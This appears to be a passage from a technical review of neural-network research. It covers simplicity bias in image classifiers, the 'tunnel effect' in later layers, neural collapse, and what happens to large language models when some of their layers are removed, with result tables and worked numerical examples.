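*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* extends this kind of test to ordinary images, where nobody has labelled the features. Morwani and colleagues split each input into two parts, one along a few chosen directions and the other containing everything else. They then combined the first part of one example with the second part of another. If the network nearly always makes the same prediction for the combined input as for the first example, it relies on the chosen directions. They also trained a second network on only the remaining part of each input to find out whether the first network had ignored useful information.

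| Data | Directions | Predictions that change when the rest is replaced | Predictions that change when the chosen directions are replaced | Accuracy of first network | Accuracy of network trained on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 6% | 47% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 12% | 90% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 7% | 36% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
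| Paired MNIST and CIFAR images | 1 | 5% | 45% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

The Waterbirds task is to tell water birds from land birds. With two equally common classes, replacing everything a network uses should change about half its predictions, so changing 47% of them is close to the maximum. On Imagenette, a small ten-class subset of ImageNet, the second network was almost eight percentage points less accurate than the first, so the first network had used some information that the rest of the input lacked.

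These directions are in the feature space of a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, which turned each image into 2,048 numbers. A network with one hidden layer then classified the images from those numbers. Even a single direction in this space can be a complicated function of the original image. The experiment therefore shows that the final classifier used few of the available features, not that the whole system computed a simple function of the image.

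In the networks in the table, the effective rank of the first layer's weights fell sharply during training. When the initialisation kept the weights near their starting values, the rank stayed high, but Morwani and colleagues still found a few directions that determined most predictions. A network can therefore rely on only a few features even when its weight matrix has high rank.

Training a second network on what the first ignored also made the two more useful in combination. On two-class Imagenette, the less accurate network correctly classified about 21% of the images that the more accurate one got wrong, compared with 4% for two networks trained independently. Averaging the two networks' outputs gave better accuracy when the researchers added noise to the 2,048 numbers. Every classifier they trained had one hidden layer, so the experiments did not test the effect of depth.

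### How the amount of data changes the choice

The compression account of Marty and colleagues, described earlier, predicts how large a training set must be before a more complex feature is worth learning. A rule's total cost is L + Nh bits, where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of training examples and h is the average number of bits needed to encode each label given the rule's prediction. A complex rule becomes cheaper than a simple one when

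$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{h_{\text{simple}} - h_{\text{complex}}}.$$

Suppose a rule based on colour takes 200 bits to describe and leaves 0.8 bits to encode per label, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.3. The shape rule needs fewer bits in total once there are more than 1,800/0.5 = 3,600 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether coloured MNIST digits were smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simpler but unreliable clue. A small pattern at the right-hand edge of the image could be a very accurate clue, but using it meant learning many different patterns. They varied the size of the training dataset and scrambled one feature at a time, as in the slab experiments.

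With more data, networks switched from colour to shape in one set of experiments and from shape to edge patterns in another. The first switch needed less data when colour was less reliable, and the second needed more data when there were more edge patterns. The predicted and observed dataset sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976, although the switches were more gradual than the theory predicts. More data can therefore help, by leading a network to stop relying on a misleading colour, or hurt, by leading it to rely on edge patterns that fail in a new setting.

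The correlation is weaker evidence for the compression account than it seems because of how the researchers estimated L. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, then added up the extra prediction loss while the networks were still learning it. A rule therefore counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. The speed at which networks learn each feature on its own predicts which one they use when both are available, but this doesn't show that networks minimise description length. The researchers did not vary depth.

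The account also gives a way to re-examine the noisy slab data. The linear feature leaves one bit of uncertainty about each of 10% of the labels, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. If the account is right, the networks should keep using the linear feature only if a slab rule takes at least 4,000 more bits to learn than it does. Training on progressively larger datasets would show whether they switch to a slab rule.

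### Larger image models

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* studies CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. Chang and colleagues separated images into coarse, medium and fine detail. They blended one image towards another, one kind of detail at a time, and measured how much the model's output changed. Their measure of simplicity bias is the model's sensitivity to coarse detail divided by its sensitivity to fine detail.

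The measure assumes that relying on fine detail takes a more complex function, but the neighbour-subtracting edge detector does so with a linear one.

To strengthen the bias, the researchers replaced ReLU with a smoother version, then trained the models further on CIFAR-10. The table compares ordinary ReLU with one of the smoother settings. Ordinary accuracy is the average over CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets with the same classes. The attack, PGD, uses the model's gradients to find small pixel changes that cause errors.

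| Model | Activation function | Coarse-to-fine ratio | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 1.59 | 90.7% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Smoother | 2.39 | 92.1% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-101 | ReLU | 0.57 | 91.8% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-101 | Smoother | 0.85 | 92.7% | 22.7% |

Networks with the stronger bias scored about one percentage point higher on ordinary images but 11 to 15 points lower under attack. The lower scores fit Shah and colleagues' argument that simplicity bias makes networks easier to fool, although smoother activation functions could also have helped the attack find useful gradients. The gain on ordinary images doesn't contradict their results. The newer test sets contain the same kinds of objects, so coarse patterns probably still match the labels. Shah and colleagues deliberately broke that match by scrambling the digits in their paired images.

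The best amount of smoothing also depended on the data. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, both ResNets did best with less smoothing than on CIFAR-10. Chang and colleagues suggest that these more detailed images require greater sensitivity to fine detail.

The comparison between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 gives conflicting evidence about depth. Before further training on CIFAR-10, the ratio of average sensitivities over five datasets is 0.47 for ResNet-50 and 0.54 for ResNet-101. The researchers conclude from the sensitivities that deeper pretrained models have a stronger simplicity bias. After the training, the order reverses, with ratios of 1.59 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ResNet-101. With only one pretrained model at each depth, the comparison can't show whether depth strengthens the bias, weakens it or has no consistent effect.

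## What do the later layers of trained networks compute?

In trained image classifiers, the later layers mostly make the representations of images in the same class more similar. This adds little accuracy on the training task and discards details useful for other tasks. In large language models, many of the later layers make small adjustments to a prediction that earlier layers have begun to form. Removing a quarter of a language model's layers can leave its multiple-choice scores nearly intact but badly damage its arithmetic. In both kinds of network, the later layers' outputs still vary with the input.

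### Edge filters and edge detectors

The first layers of image classifiers often contain filters that respond to edges, and later layers combine their output with other features to recognise objects. These filters have little to do with the edge detectors in Zhang and colleagues' single-image experiment, where "edge detector" described what a whole network of intermediate depth did to an image.

A network can contain edge filters and still copy its input. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 3, 5 and 4, with a zero of padding on the left, subtracting each pixel's left-hand neighbour gives 3, 2 and −1. The running totals of these differences, from left to right, are 3, 5 and 4 again. A network whose first layer computes the differences and whose later layers compute the running totals is an identity map. The progression from edges to objects within one classifier is therefore unrelated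 to the progression from copying to outlines to a constant output across networks of different depths.

### Linear probes

Linear probes can test the common view that each layer of a classifier extracts more complex features than the one before and so improves the network's performance. Researchers freeze a trained network, record its activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from them. The probe's accuracy on new images measures how well flat boundaries separate the classes at that layer. Unlike the averaging classifier that Zhang and colleagues used, a probe learns weights, so it can ignore a large component that all the images share and use a small one that distinguishes them.

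Probe accuracy can rise from one layer to the next even though no layer can add information about the input, because a layer can make the existing information easier for a probe to use. Suppose the input is two bits, a and b, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe on the raw bits can get at most three of the four cases right. If a layer computes u = max(0, a + b) and v = max(0, a + b − 1), then u − 2v equals the label in every case, so a linear probe on u and v can get all four right.

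### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues attached probes to every layer of trained image classifiers. Probe accuracy rose through the early layers and then levelled off well before the last layer. They call the early layers the extractor and the later ones the tunnel. The tunnel begins at the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% under a stricter definition.

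The table gives that layer for a fully connected network with 1,024 units per layer, VGG-19 (a CNN without residual connections) and ResNet-34. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Dataset | Layers | Tunnel begins (95%) | Tunnel begins (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 19 | 8 | 8 |
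| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 34 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 34 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 34 | 17 | 17 |

The tunnel takes up more than half of the fully connected network and VGG-19, but as little as an eighth of ResNet-34. It adds little compared with the extractor, but its contribution isn't always negligible and depends on the threshold used to mark where the tunnel starts. If a network's final accuracy is 90%, a probe at 95% of that level gets 85.5% of the images right. The remaining layers then cut the error from 14.5% to 10%, which removes almost a third of the mistakes.

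Masarczyk and colleagues also varied depth. In fully connected networks with 6 to 12 layers, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, so extra layers only lengthened it. In both VGG-16 and VGG-19, it began at layer 7. More classes shortened the tunnel. In ResNet-34 trained on CINIC-10, it began at layer 9 with three classes and at layer 17 with all ten.

A trained network can depend on its tunnel layers even when the task doesn't require them. The tunnel layers' weights changed much less during training than the extractor's did, but resetting them to their starting values made the network considerably less accurate. Networks trained from scratch without the tunnel layers did about as well as the full network, and performance fell noticeably only when the network was shorter than the original extractor.

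### What compression costs on other data

To measure how much the tunnel degrades a network's features, Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then trained probes on their layers to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases the probes were most accurate on the last layer before the tunnel, and accuracy fell from there on. Probes for several other datasets showed the same decline, which was smallest for STL-10, a dataset that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. These tests measure how useful a layer's features are for a new classifier, not how well the original classifier handles unusual images.

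In another experiment, researchers trained VGG-19 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They saved the extractor and the tunnel after each task and recombined them, using a separate final classifier for each task.

| Extractor saved after | Tunnel saved after | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | First task | 92.0% | 56.8% |
| First task | Second task | 92.5% | 58.0% |
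| Second task | Second task | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| Second task | First task | 50.7% | 93.7% |

Swapping the tunnels made almost no difference when both tasks had five classes, so the tunnel seems to compress the extractor's output in much the same way for both tasks. When the first task had more classes than the second, its tunnel worked for both tasks, but the second task's tunnel did badly on the first.

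The network lost much of its accuracy on the first task while training on the second, and part of that loss came from the tunnel. A classifier retrained for the first task reached 56.1% accuracy when attached to the end of the tunnel and 74.4% when attached directly to the extractor.

### Collapse within each class

The compression resembles neural collapse, in which each class's representations gather around a separate point. In VGG-19's tunnel, the clusters tightened and their centres moved further apart. In the fully connected and VGG networks, the number of directions the representations used fell to roughly the number of classes. Exact collapse would leave at most nine directions for ten classes, because ten points can't vary around their average in more than that. ResNet-34 kept more directions and compressed less steadily.

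A small example shows how collapse differs from a constant output. Suppose the first number in each pair encodes whether the image shows a plane or a truck, and the second encodes whether the photograph was taken by day or night.

| Later layers | Plane, day | Plane, night | Truck, day | Truck, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) |
| Collapse each class | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
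| Output a constant | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A collapsed network gives the same output for every input in a class, but it is as sensitive as before to the difference between classes. A probe on its output can still tell planes from trucks perfectly, but can only guess whether it was day or night. If the output were the same for all inputs, the probe could only guess at both. The collapse also explains why the network does worse on other data, since a new task may need distinctions that the old labels ignored.

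If a classifier had only one class, collapse would amount to a constant output. Zhang and colleagues trained on one image, with only one target, so keeping inputs apart did nothing to reduce the training loss. A tendency to merge all inputs that share a target would look like collapse in a classifier and like a constant output in their experiment. This is only an analogy, because their networks produced images and didn't train on labels.

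### Removing layers from language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Most current ones are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f_\ell\big(x^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The function f has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small fully connected network then processes each token separately.

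If a layer adds very little, the model might manage without it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested this on models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. To remove n layers, they looked for the block of n whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as its input, measured by

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right).$$

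This distance is 0 for identical directions and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. The most similar blocks were usually deep in the network, but almost never at the very end. After removing a block, the researchers connected the layers on either side of it and trained the network a little more on ordinary web text to recover lost performance.

Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, barely changed as more layers were removed, then suddenly fell to 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

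| Models | Share of layers removed when MMLU accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Accuracy on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, followed the same pattern. But in Llama-2-70B, removing any layers lowered the scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The error in predicting ordinary text also rose steadily as more layers were removed.

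Removing layers hurts performance partly because the layers after the gap receive inputs unlike those they received in training. Removing the deepest layers except the last one worked badly at first, but after further training to repair the network, it worked about as well as using similarity to choose which block of layers to remove. A removal test without this repair therefore overstates what the missing layers contributed.

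In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-7B and LLaMA2-13B, without retraining the models afterwards. Removing a layer beyond about the eighteenth usually had little effect on the MMLU score, and sometimes improved it slightly. BERT-Large, an older language model, instead lost the most accuracy on a reading test when the researchers removed its deep layers.

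### Why the contributions shrink

BERT-Large normalises the residual stream after each addition, whereas the other three models normalise only the copy of it that each layer reads. Sun and colleagues trained two small models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalise, and found the same contrast between them. This is good evidence that the placement of normalisation affects which layers matter, at least in small models.

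When a layer normalises only its own copy, the stream keeps growing and later layers turn it less, as in the normalised residual blocks described earlier. The derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input is

$$I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)}{\partial x},$$

where LN is the normalisation and I is the identity matrix. Normalising divides by the standard deviation σ of the stream, so the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/σ. At σ = 10, a small change in the stream changes the layer's addition by a tenth as much as it would at σ = 1. As σ grows, the layer gets closer to an identity map.

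The theory doesn't determine how close the deep layers' derivatives get to the identity matrix. Assuming independent, normally distributed weights, Sun and colleagues prove that the stream's variance σ² grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. At layer 20, 1/σ would be about 0.00005 if the variance at layer ℓ were e^ℓ, and 0.22 if it were ℓ. Their measurements are more convincing than these bounds. In a trained LLaMA2-7B, the derivatives of the deep layers were close to the identity matrix. They propose dividing each layer's normalised input by √ℓ, and report lower training loss for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

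### Small steps that add up

Layers that each contribute little can together contribute a lot. Suppose the residual stream starts with length 1 and each of 20 layers adds a vector of length 0.1 at right angles to the stream's starting direction. One layer alone turns the stream by 5.7°. All 20 together turn it by 24° if their vectors are at right angles to each other, and by 63° if the vectors all point the same way.

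*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines what each layer's addition to the residual stream does, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. Relative to the stream, these additions shrank sharply around the middle of the model and grew again only in the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how everything after it changed.

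Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what the remaining layers computed, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. Skipping second-half layers only for the earlier tokens in a text hardly changed the predictions for later tokens. The second half therefore seems to work on the next token without producing intermediate results that the model uses again. Consistent with this, applying the model's output layer directly to the stream at each depth gave predictions that started to approach the final one at about the halfway point.

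A model that solved problems step by step through its layers should use the later layers more for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues computed the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens, for maths problems of increasing difficulty and for questions that chain several facts. The average did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. They also trained linear maps to predict the representations in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from those in the 1.5-billion version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread the smaller one's computation over more layers.

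These tests used few examples, typically 10 or 20 at a time. The fixed use of depth may also come from how language models learn, since small transformers trained only on maths problems did use more layers for later steps. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports mixed results for models with up to 14 billion parameters. After one kind of fine-tuning, models did not reach plausible answers any earlier on easier problems, although they began combining information in earlier layers.

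*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that later layers also have little effect on one another in models of protein sequences, especially in larger ones. In a model with 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the second-half layers hardly affected the layers after them. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds that Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason at length, underuse their depth.

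Even so, Csordás and colleagues found that among 132 language models, deeper ones tended to score higher, even after allowing for other aspects of size. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes one way similar layers could produce this gain. If each layer makes its own noisy estimate of the same correction, averaging the estimates reduces the error. With 80 independent estimates, removing one raises the expected squared error by about 1.3%, while removing 40 doubles it. No single layer would seem important, but the model would still need most of them for its best performance.

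### Which abilities fail

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) studied what layers do by removing 25% of them from several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and retraining the rest on answers written by the original model. A Llama model kept nearly 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice and similar tests, but only 63.4% on tasks that required writing a solution, a program or a summary.

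Training the shortened models specifically on GSM8K problems helped, but didn't close the gap.

| Model | Original GSM8K accuracy | After removing layers | Best after retraining on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | | 11.3% |

Some of the errors were elementary. One shortened model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens each laying 6 eggs a day, but then gave the total as 364 instead of 192. Others closed a square bracket in a program with a round one.

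Errors that accumulate over long answers can't fully explain why removing layers lowers accuracy. Such errors can add up quickly. If each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, the whole solution is right 82% of the time, and at 90% per step it is right only 35% of the time. But Shrestha and colleagues also tested sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the model only had to produce a single digit. Average accuracy fell to 29% when they removed a quarter of the layers, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU scores held up after layer removal even when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

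More extensive retraining may repair more of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion more tokens, and it still performed poorly at simple arithmetic. However, its developers had reported stronger results only after additional training on maths, code and instructions, which this version lacked.

### Refinement or reasoning?

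These results could mean that the later layers only refine a prediction. Gromov and colleagues instead favour the reading that the early layers store knowledge and the later ones carry out harder computations. The two readings are partly compatible, because a small refinement can change the model's answer when the top scores are close. Suppose removing some layers lowers the right answer's score by 0.2. If that answer led by 3, the model would still get the question right, but if it led by 0.1, the model would get it wrong. The model would then fail on hard questions, where the lead is small, and still answer easy ones correctly, even if the layers had made the same kind of adjustment to both.

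Some evidence also casts doubt on a clean division between layers that store knowledge and layers used for reasoning. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, the layers most important for arithmetic were deep in Qwen but near the middle in Llama, and removing some of Llama's deep layers made almost no difference to maths or code. Csordás and colleagues looked for step-by-step composition in the later layers and did not find it. However, removing layers lowers scores most consistently on tests like GSM8K, so the later layers must contribute something to these tests that multiple-choice scores don't capture.

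The evidence is consistent with the later layers making small refinements that matter little for most answers but a great deal for some. It doesn't support treating these layers as unnecessary. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) also distinguishes a reduced contribution from a useless one, though it cites work in which predictions read from an intermediate layer were better than the model's final predictions.

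### Near-identity layers and constant outputs

Studies of layer removal and studies of random networks both describe deep representations as similar, but they measure different kinds of similarity. Gromov and colleagues compare the representations of one input at two layers, where high similarity means that the layers in between change the representation little. Studies of random networks measure the angle between the representations of two inputs at the same layer, where a small angle means that the network is losing the difference between the inputs.

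A layer that leaves its input unchanged keeps every difference between inputs. If each of 20 layers shrinks the difference between two inputs by 1%, 82% of it remains at the end, but if each layer halves it, about a millionth remains. Twenty exact identity layers would copy an image perfectly. Zhang and colleagues' shallow CNNs approximately copied their input, but their 20-layer ones failed to. The later layers of the 20-layer networks were far from identity maps, since the last ten began to draw a 7 when the researchers gave them a different image.

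The language models in these studies all have residual connections, so a model with an underused layer behaves like a shallower model and still responds to its prompt.

Layers that each change their input only slightly can still make the output nearly constant if they all shrink the same differences between inputs. A layer that shrinks them by 5% is close to an identity map, but 100 such layers leave only 0.6% of the original difference. Measuring layers one at a time can't rule this out, so a test for constancy has to compare the whole network's outputs on different inputs.
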